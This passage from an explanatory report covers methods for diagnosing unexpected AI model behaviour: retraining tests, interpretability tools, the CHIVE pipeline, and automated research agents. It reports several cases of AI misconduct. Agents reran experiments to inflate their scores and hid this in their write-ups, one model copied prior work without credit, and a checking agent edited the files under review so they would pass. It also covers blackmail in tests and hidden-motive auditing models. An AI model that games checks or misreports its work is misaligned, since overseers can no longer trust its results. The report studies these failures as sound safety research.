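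Neither finding explained why goblins appeared in responses without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI suspected that the habit had spread from responses with the prompt, so it tracked mentions during training both with and without it. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, although the reward applied only with the prompt. Later training could have strengthened the habit by reusing the model's own outputs, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training data.

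OpenAI's explanation is convincing because it accounts for the concentration of goblin mentions in the Nerdy personality, the reward's preference for them and their spread beyond that personality. But it doesn't include the most direct test, which would be to repeat the training with only that reward removed. Mentions fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but that would have happened even if the reward had played no part, since users no longer received the prompt. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data, so a decline in future models wouldn't show how much each change had contributed. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and the company had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of goblins.

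Developers can also find a remedy without establishing the cause. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that Anthropic traced the blackmail behaviour in its earlier models to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, with little practice in using tools. Training on examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas lowered misbehaviour from 22 to 15 percent, and adding explicit ethical reasoning to the examples lowered it to 3 percent. The comparison is a good test of the remedy, but it doesn't show that a lack of such reasoning caused the original behaviour, because the new training might have corrected a problem with another cause.

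### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

Repeating even one stage of training for a large model can be too expensive to do for every candidate explanation. Comparing saved checkpoints is a good first step because it can rule out every stage before the behaviour appeared. Researchers can then narrow down the data before they retrain. In the OLMo study, ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with Goodfire's method, $320 with a method based on the training gradients, and $500 with a judge model. These figures exclude retraining and the work of setting up Goodfire's method. Researchers can also train a smaller model on the suspect data, though it may not learn the same behaviour.

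Rare behaviours can be hard to find even when both checkpoints are available. Goodfire's *Model Diff Amplification* offers a way to exaggerate the difference between them. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. The method adds a multiple of the difference between the two checkpoints' scores to those of the later one:

amplified = after + α × (after − before),

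where α is a positive number. If training made a word slightly more likely, amplification makes it much more likely. A behaviour that normally appears once in a million samples can then show up in far fewer, without any retraining. The method can't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, and a large α may produce behaviour that neither checkpoint would show on its own. Once researchers know what to look for, they can write prompts likely to bring it out and compare its rate in the two original checkpoints.

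## Using explanations drawn from the model's internals

Editing prompts and repeating training can show what changes a model's behaviour, but some explanations concern internal states that are hard to isolate with an edit. For example, a model may suspect that it is being tested without writing this down. Researchers therefore also examine a model's internal activations and use language models to describe them in words, which is called *automated interpretability*. Anthropic tried several such tools in the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

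A language model writes the description of an activation, so the description can be wrong in the same ways as any other answer from an investigator model, even though it can look like a direct view of what the studied model was thinking. It may also only repeat what a careful reader could have learned from the transcript.

### Labelling features

Neurons are hard to label because each one usually helps represent many unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that breaks activations into more meaningful parts. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and reproduces each activation by adding together only a few of them. Some features correspond to recognisable concepts, but the network is trained only to reproduce activations accurately from a few features, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

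A dictionary often has tens of thousands of features, so language models do the labelling:

1. A program runs a large collection of text through the studied model and saves passages in which the feature is strongly active.
2. A language model reads these passages and describes what they have in common, such as "the phrase 'so far'".
3. A second language model reads the description and predicts where the feature will be active in new passages.
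4. A program compares the predictions with the real activations and scores the description.

| Score | What the second model does | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how active the feature is on each token | 0 |
| Detection | Picks out the passages in which the feature is active | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature | 0.5 |
| Purity | Rates how well passages fit the description, to check whether the strongest activations belong to that concept alone | Varies |

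A high score means the description predicts when the feature is active. The feature might still respond to something else that often occurs with what the description names, and the model might not use the feature for anything.

### How far to trust the scores

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether high automated interpretability scores show that a network has learned something. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. In the larger models, features from the random copies often scored about as well as features from the trained originals. Scores fell to near chance when the researchers replaced each input token with fresh random numbers, so the method can detect a complete lack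 of structure.

Features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens. Even a random network preserves some information about its input, so a feature that responds only to "Tuesday" can get an accurate description and a high score. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but the scores don't measure this. So a researcher who explains an anomaly with a high-scoring feature still needs evidence that the behaviour depends on that feature.

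The score of an individual feature is also unstable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features in each of two models. They then repeated the scoring with different text collections, random draws of example passages, explaining models and paraphrases of the descriptions. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature).

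An ICC of 1 means every feature keeps its score when the procedure changes, and an ICC near 0 means the score depends almost entirely on the procedure. When only the random draw of passages changed, the ICC was at most 0.35 for every type of score in both models, and about zero for simulation and purity. For every type except fuzzing, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance.

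Together, the choices of procedure accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder, which never accounted for more than 11 percent. Average scores were steadier, and in the smaller model the mean detection score ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four text collections. A published average can therefore be fairly reliable even if the score for the feature an investigator is studying is not. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several draws and treating the results with caution if the ICC is below 0.5. They used a single scoring model and one layer of each network, so scores may be more or less stable in other set-ups.

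A better description can get a lower score. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 descriptions from Delphi, a widely used labelling program, and judged 19 of them faulty. Seven of those described the feature's inputs when its effect on the next word would have explained it better. On 27 features, Delphi's descriptions averaged 83.8 percent, those of an agent that could run experiments averaged 81.6, and those of human experts averaged 67.6. For one feature, an expert's description covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59 percent for detection, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5.

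Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts lost points for covering weaker and messier activations, which made their descriptions harder for the scoring model to apply. The sample is small, and Parkhamchuk and Payne chose their own criteria for a good description. But they also saw their agent move towards Delphi's style as they adjusted its instructions, because that style scored well.

### An agent that seemed to match experts

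An agent can also choose its own experiments to investigate the parts of a network. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 six tasks that human researchers had already analysed. Each involved a *circuit*, a group of components that together perform a task. Most of the components were attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. In one task, the model being studied has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

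For each component, the agent could check which words the head attended to, translate the network's intermediate states into likely next words, or replace the component's output with the output it produced on another prompt. The agent proposed three to five hypotheses at a time, then tested and revised them, making an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then matched the agent's descriptions to those in the published papers.

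The agent seemed competitive with the experts, but so did a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and answered once. Freedom to choose experiments therefore brought no consistent improvement on this measure. Haklay and colleagues also found two problems with using published answers as the standard:

- *Claude had memorised some findings.* Without any data, it could recite the circuit for the Mary and John task, including the positions of individual heads. It hadn't mentioned recognising the task during the analysis. For another task, it guessed a mechanism similar to the published one.
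- *The reference answers were sometimes doubtful.* One paper had labelled a component a "previous-token head". On 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases, so an agent could lose points for a more accurate description.

The researchers tested how much Claude relied on memory by blending the experimental results it was given with randomly shuffled versions. Accuracy dropped substantially once the shuffled results made up more than 70 percent of the blend, so Claude was using the evidence. Its resistance to smaller amounts of noise is harder to interpret, because it could have remembered the answer or still recognised the pattern.

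Haklay and colleagues propose a way to score groupings of attention heads without a published answer to compare against. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. For each pair of heads, they separately swapped the weights that determine which tokens a head attends to and those that determine what it passes on, then averaged the changes in the model's predictions. A grouping scores well if swaps within a group have little effect and swaps between groups have a large one.

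On a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18 across five tasks, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the experts' scored between 0.02 and 0.21. On all five tasks, the agent's average was better than chance but below the experts' score. The measure can't replace checking the explanations themselves, because a correct group of heads with a wrong description would score just as well. Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

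### Describing a single activation

Some newer tools describe an activation directly, without a dictionary of features. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Such questions can steer the oracle toward a particular answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that simple rewording raised or lowered their oracles' evaluation scores by about 10 percent. The oracles also confidently made up answers.

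A *natural-language autoencoder* needs no question. It consists of two models adapted from the studied model. The verbaliser turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor tries to recreate the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is the original activation, ĥ its reconstruction and h̄ the average activation. A value of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

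This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers kept it readable by first training the verbaliser on summaries written by Claude, then penalising it for straying too far from that style. The descriptions still often contain false details. For a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore pay more attention to general themes and to claims that recur across several tokens. Both were more often accurate when the researchers could check them against the text.

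*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) raises the more basic objection that accurate reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does. Similarly, a passport number identifies a person without describing them.

The verbaliser might also just restate nearby text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this "text inversion" and describes it as the usual objection to such tools. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work in which the transcript alone was enough to solve existing verbaliser benchmarks. A fair test must therefore compare the tool with a reader who has only the transcript.

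### CHIVE

Karvonen and colleagues made this comparison with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), the pipeline that found the randomNum error. It has four steps:

1. *Sample.* The studied model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. *Screen.* An investigator model, in most cases Claude Opus 4.6, looks through these answers for surprising behaviours that occur at least 30 percent of the time. For each one, it writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour and stays fixed from then on.
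3. *Investigate.* An agent runs 5 to 15 counterfactual experiments per behaviour. In each, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and another model answers the fixed question for every response.
4. *Verify.* A judge model rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation on a scale from 1 to 10. The evaluation used only investigations that scored at least 8.

CHIVE produces both an explanation and a set of measured effects. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong, so they used only the measured effects to evaluate the tools. They turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. True claims came from edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false claims came from edits that had changed it by at most 15. The false claims were plausible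 because the agent had thought each edit worth testing.

The researchers then removed claims with a vague mechanism, an effect that didn't reproduce, or an edit that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. A predictor model read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In three other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to one tool, which was an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The predictor could use these tools only to read activations, because changing the activations or the prompt would have come close to running the experiment.

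The table gives the probability that the predictor rated a random true claim above a random false one, a measure called AUROC. Guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
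| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with a second studied model, Qwen3-8B, and with different numbers of tool calls. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool, also without success.

### Why the tools didn't help

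The predictor did use the tools' output, which sometimes helped. When a user asked for a small model to build a chatbot, Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said the chatbot had to reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions gave no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from those that can't, so the predictor lowered its probability for the claim from 0.50 to 0.25. The edit had no effect on the recommendation.

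In another case, the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked what goals streamers on Twitch set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default eliminated the behaviour. But the descriptions were about giving examples of famous streamers, and xqc is a famous streamer, so the predictor concluded that the default didn't matter and lowered its estimate from 0.56 to 0.32.

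Karvonen and colleagues think the tools fail because their output almost never links a cause to its effect. The output usually described both the feature of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but the transcript already showed both. They examined 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour, and found only three where the autoencoder's output explicitly identified the feature as the cause.

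Weaker hints were more common. A judge model found at least one for 47 percent of true claims, but also for 30 percent of false ones. Adding the hints to the transcript-based predictions improved the AUROC by only 0.001. With the autoencoder, Opus also predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones, so the losses and gains roughly cancelled out.

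Later work on better autoencoders supports the same conclusion. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave Qwen3-8B a set of 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. If Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge model used the autoencoder's description of Qwen's activations to decide whether the mark had caused the error. Several changes to the method raised scores on most of their tests, but neither those changes nor training beyond the first 100 steps made a difference on this one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

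### What the comparison leaves open

CHIVE's design favours explanations drawn from the transcript over those drawn from the model's internals. Every true claim involves a cause that can be removed by editing the prompt, so the cause is always in the text the predictor reads. Most of the behaviours are also simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in short stories. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent its situation more distinctly, which could make its activations easier to interpret. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

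Karvonen and colleagues stress that their test is a proxy for the cases where researchers most need these tools, when no experiment can check the answer. Still, the tools' failure on simple, checkable causes is some reason to doubt them on harder ones. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on the tools are only "suggestive evidence". Three of the four researchers helped develop natural-language autoencoders, so this conclusion doesn't come from critics of the method.

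Many claims about what a model believed are partly claims about what caused its behaviour. For example, the claim that a model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it thought the bypass was illegitimate. An activation recorded after the bypass can't establish this, because a model can recognise an act as deceptive afterwards without having planned to deceive.

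### Training models to predict their own behaviour

The experiments from CHIVE can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B their own transcripts and trained them to answer yes or no to claims about how an edit would affect their behaviour. They used about 40,000 examples for each model. The 28,330 investigations behind the smaller model's data cost roughly $26,000.

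On investigations held out from training, both models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts. The training also carried over to a different test, in which users gave their own opinion before asking for a moral judgement. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said that removing the opinion would change its judgement. Afterwards, it said so in 82 percent of cases where this was true and 9 percent where it was false. The larger model still said so too rarely, in only 11 percent of the true cases.

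These models don't seem to have learned to examine their own internals. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen, and Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The result was the same when they swapped the roles. But an earlier study of planted hints found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, so the question remains open. For now, researchers should treat a trained model's answer as a prediction based on learned patterns in its behaviour. If researchers can make the edit, running the experiment gives a better answer.

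### Evidence in favour of the tools

Natural-language autoencoders have helped in real investigations, including the case mentioned earlier in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt reached the word "vodka", its most obvious Russian cue. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". These results led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect the training data, where they found the half-translated examples.

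In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which could have looked like deception. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer while reading the question, and a separate method that traces influence through the network supported this. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

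Researchers can also use the descriptions in experiments. In one, when Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", they replaced the rabbit theme in the description with a mouse theme. They turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This is much stronger evidence than the description alone, because the intervention could have failed to change the rhyme.

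The tools may also detect suspicions that a model doesn't write down. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions showed signs that Claude recognised an evaluation in 26 percent of problems from a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. Making prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, and strengthening activation patterns associated with being tested raised it. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same results would occur if the activations represented only the prompts' artificial style, not a belief about being tested.

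The best evidence that these tools help comes from a model that Marks and colleagues built with a hidden motive for an auditing game. Without access to the training data, an agent with a natural-language autoencoder discovered the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, while agents without one succeeded in less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to do something odd, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and found descriptions that linked the behaviour to "known reward model biases". Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to keep a word secret. They recovered the word for most of the models by describing how each model's activations differed from those of the original.

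### Why both results can be true

The auditing game and CHIVE involve different kinds of causes. Training a model to hide a motive or a secret word puts something into its activations that doesn't appear in the prompt. If a description of the model's activations on a recipe mentions errors in reward models, an auditor can see at once that this is out of place. In CHIVE, the cause is already in the prompt, and the hard part is deciding which of its many details matters. A tool that lists what the model represents helps find hidden content but doesn't help much with choosing among those details.

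The language-switching case shares features with both. Its cause was in the training data and couldn't be seen in the transcript, but a language model could still guess it. Given only a description of the behaviour, Opus 4.5 named the faulty training data among its first three guesses in 6 of 10 attempts, and the older Opus 4.1 did so in all 10. The autoencoder may have saved the researchers time or made them more confident, but they didn't run an investigation without it, so nobody can tell how much it contributed.

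Karvonen and colleagues expect a leading model to come up with a roughly correct explanation for almost any unexpected behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, researchers mainly need help choosing between explanations, and the tools failed at that. The expectation is less plausible for models trained to conceal something, since investigators in AuditBench often missed the true cause even with ten guesses.

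A tool that describes a model's activations can reveal something the model is unable to report and still be of little use to an investigator with a stronger model. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer a writer's age or native language, or the period in which a book was written. Qwen was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself, but Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone than Qwen did.

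### When to use them and what to report

If a prompt edit can test an explanation, making the edit is better than interpreting activations. Interpretability tools are more useful when the transcript doesn't show the suspected cause, such as a motive instilled in training or the model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested. They can then suggest new explanations or support an existing one. Where possible, the researcher should follow up by changing the relevant activations and comparing the effect with that of a random change of the same size.

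The compute required also limits their use. A natural-language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens. Researchers therefore have to select passages, and they should do so before reading any descriptions, because otherwise they can keep looking until they find a striking one.

Any report that relies on a tool for reading the model's internals should compare the tool's results with those obtained from the transcripts alone. The researcher can give the same investigator model the same transcripts in several sessions with the tool and several without, then report which candidate explanations appeared only with the tool and how often. Karvonen and colleagues note that most case studies in system cards, the reports developers publish about their models, lack such a comparison.

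It also helps to apply the tool to runs without the anomaly. Suppose the tool's descriptions mention a grader in 12 of 40 runs where the model cheats and in 11 of 40 honest runs. These descriptions give almost no reason to think that awareness of a grader led the model to cheat.

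## Handing the whole investigation to AI agents

In the methods described so far, a person usually decides what to test, or at least reads the results before the next step. An *automated science pipeline* leaves all of this to AI agents. Take the coding model that leaves the tests failing in 60 of 200 runs, up from 24. A pipeline would investigate it like this:

1. An agent proposes an explanation, such as that the new version runs out of tokens.
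2. It plans an experiment and writes the code.
3. It runs the experiment and computes the new failure rate.
4. It interprets the result and decides whether to try something else.
5. It writes a report, which another agent may review and send back.

CHIVE, the pipeline that explains odd behaviours by editing prompts, automates a narrow kind of investigation. More ambitious systems also choose what to measure, which data to use and when to stop.

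When an agent runs the whole investigation, an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Suppose the agent's code drops every run in which the testing tool returned no report. Runs that timed out disappear from the data, and the agent correctly calculates a percentage from the remaining runs and then explains that misleading figure. A researcher who looked at a few runs between stages would probably notice that some were missing. If each of five stages has an independent 90 percent chance of going right, and nobody catches errors along the way, about 59 percent of investigations (0.9⁵) will be free of mistakes.

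Someone reading an agent's report is also less able to judge the result. Researchers who run their own experiments remember the analyses they abandoned and can allow for them, but a reader of the report knows only about the attempts described in it.

### Tests on real research questions

Two experiments in 2026 gave agents questions that human researchers had already worked on, but whose answers the agents hadn't seen. The first, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method recently invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

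On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But the method made training much slower, and that figure fell to 15 percent when the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded gains that didn't come from the method. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The write-ups made the work look better than the transcripts did. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The transcripts show that both agents knew this would inflate their results, and Fable 5 acknowledged that it was repeating runs only to get a checkpoint with a higher score. Its write-up referred to these repeats briefly, while Sol's left them out. Both write-ups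 also described the agents' methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work those methods were based on.

Newer models probably saw the SDPO paper during training but still didn't match its result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly copying SDPO without crediting it. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. An agent investigating an anomaly could abandon the true explanation in the same way.

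The second experiment, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), used more open-ended questions, taken from two unpublished papers. One paper's central question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other's was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives a new kind of data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional GPU time for each question. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

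The agents did the engineering almost without help. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. They were much worse at judging evidence. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable, but the agents rejected them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the model's internals held no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this inference "a huge leap".

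The same habit would cause mistakes when agents try to explain anomalies. It takes about 325 runs per condition to reliably detect a halving in how often Kimi K2 Thinking bypasses the type check. An agent that did only 30 per condition would probably see no clear difference and reject a true explanation.

Criticism from AI reviewers didn't help the agents much either, although it included many of the objections that the human experts later made. One reviewer, built into the set-up, never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

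Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. However, they repeated the tabular-data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw most of the same failures.

In that repeat, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to game the evaluation. Sol recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result, whereas in Owen and Bye's experiment the same model hid its reruns. Perhaps asking an agent to improve a single number encourages it to inflate that number, while asking for a sound paper doesn't. There are too few runs to establish this, but the possibility is a reason not to tell an agent that its task is to raise an explanation's score.

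### Success rates by type of task

Companies have more data on ordinary research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's researchers use coding agents, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports its main estimates. Without human help, agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

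These figures cover tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and an agent can complete a task such as "find out why refusals rose" and still give the wrong reason. The figures therefore don't measure how likely an agent is to explain an anomaly correctly. They do suggest that researchers should ask how well agents perform each part of an investigation, because performance varies widely and a single overall rate doesn't show that.

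Such estimates also go out of date quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models averaged 65 percent on a collection of real office tasks, including planning research projects, at the research group Epoch AI.

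### Faults that the finished paper hides

Outcomes alone don't show how an agent reached its conclusion. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, therefore audited the choices of two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task in which a program must learn a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes, so neither system could have memorised results for it. They looked for four faults:

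- *Choosing easy benchmarks.* Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list 82 percent of the time, whatever their order. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best earlier score for each dataset, 47 percent of its choices came from the easiest group, compared with 18 percent when it couldn't.
- *Leaking test data into training.* The researchers flipped 20 or 30 percent of the test labels, so an honest method shouldn't score much above 80 or 70 percent. Neither system trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97 to 100 percent in 4 of 20 runs, after using only part of the dataset or making up a new one. Its papers sometimes didn't mention this.
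- *Choosing a flattering metric.* The systems could use two equally valid measures of accuracy. The researchers found no deliberate misuse, but the order of the list mattered. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-based measure in all 20 runs where it came first, and both measures in 17 of the 20 where it came second.
- *Selecting results after the fact.* Each system chose the most promising of five experiments. The researchers then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 now chose that experiment 49 percent of the time, up from zero, and Agent Laboratory did so 10 percent of the time, up from 1.

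(In a talk about this work, Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, said that the systems do look at test data during training, but the paper's results don't support that.)

The fourth fault is the most serious for explaining anomalies. Held-out transcripts, like any test set, are supposed to be used for one final measurement. If a pipeline checks every candidate explanation against them and reports the best one, they no longer provide an independent test of that explanation, but the report can still include the true statement that it passed on held-out data.

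Luo and colleagues then measured how often a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect each fault. They gave it 200 projects per fault, half of which had the fault. The judge was right 51 percent of the time when it saw only the finished paper, which is no better than guessing, and 74 percent of the time when it also saw the logs and code. The gain was largest for data leakage, where accuracy rose from 46 to 80 percent.

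Even with full access, the judge raised a false alarm on 30 percent of the sound projects. If only one project in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of the judge's alarms would be correct. Real faults may be harder to find than the ones in this experiment, some of which the researchers inserted by hand. The researchers also gave the judge the logs and the code at the same time, so we can't tell from this experiment which helped more.

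The two audited systems ran on older models, and current agents may avoid some of these faults, but the general problem with reading only the paper remains. The 2026 audit *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* likewise concludes that the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reviews papers, can't be trusted on its own. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, this reviewer was the most lenient available. It recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

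### Rerunning the work

Code is more useful to an auditor who runs it. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent, a group of agents that check interpretability research by redoing parts of it. They receive the plan, the code and data, instructions for running the code, and the final report. They check three things:

- *Coherence.* An agent compares the code with the plan and the conclusions with the results.
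- *Reproducibility.* An agent repeats the experiments without seeing the report, so that it can't copy the numbers. Another agent compares the new results with the original ones.
- *Generalisation.* An agent tests whether the findings hold for another model, new data or a related task.

Bai and colleagues applied it to 30 projects. In ten, an agent replicated published research, in another ten, an agent worked on an open question, and people carried out the remaining ten. More than 90 percent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80 percent failed at least one coherence check.

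Some failures were in the calculations and others in the interpretation. In one project, an agent computed its main correlation from only the first 20 examples and didn't disclose this. It reported 0.66, while the full dataset gave 0.72. In another, an agent claimed to have found the circuit for the Mary and John task and wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis. By its own calculation, the circuit retained −4.2 percent of the model's performance, meaning it slightly favoured the wrong name. Repeating the calculation would have confirmed this number without exposing the false conclusion. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), an earlier account of the project, describes an agent that claimed to have removed components to test their importance, although its code didn't remove any.

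Three human experts worked through the same checklists and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed. It agreed with the experts on more than 80 percent of the checks. Versions that could read the code but not run it, or could read only the report, agreed with them on about 45 percent on average, partly because these versions gave too many projects failing marks. The experts averaged 2.2 hours per project, while MechEvalAgent usually needed less than half an hour for a project done by an agent and about an hour for one done by a person.

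The comparison somewhat favours MechEvalAgent. It examined each project three times and recorded a failure if any attempt found one, whereas one expert examined each project once. The experts rated the tool's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they were also among the paper's authors, so ratings from outsiders would be stronger evidence.

The checking agents can misbehave too. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, although its instructions prohibited this, and the researchers had to restrict its access. Tan (2025) acknowledges in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that nobody yet knows how to evaluate such an evaluator.

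Having a second agent repeat an investigation can't reveal a mistake that both investigations share. If the first agent's code drops the runs that timed out, a second agent using that code will reproduce the wrong failure rate. To check a surprising result, a researcher could ask the second agent to write its own counting code from a description of the behaviour, and then read the runs that the two programs classify differently.

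### What a checker makes possible

The main argument for delegation is that agents can test more explanations than a person can. An automated investigation with CHIVE costs a dollar or two. A person with a week to explain an anomaly might test five explanations, while a pipeline could test fifty, including unlikely ones that nobody would otherwise have tested.

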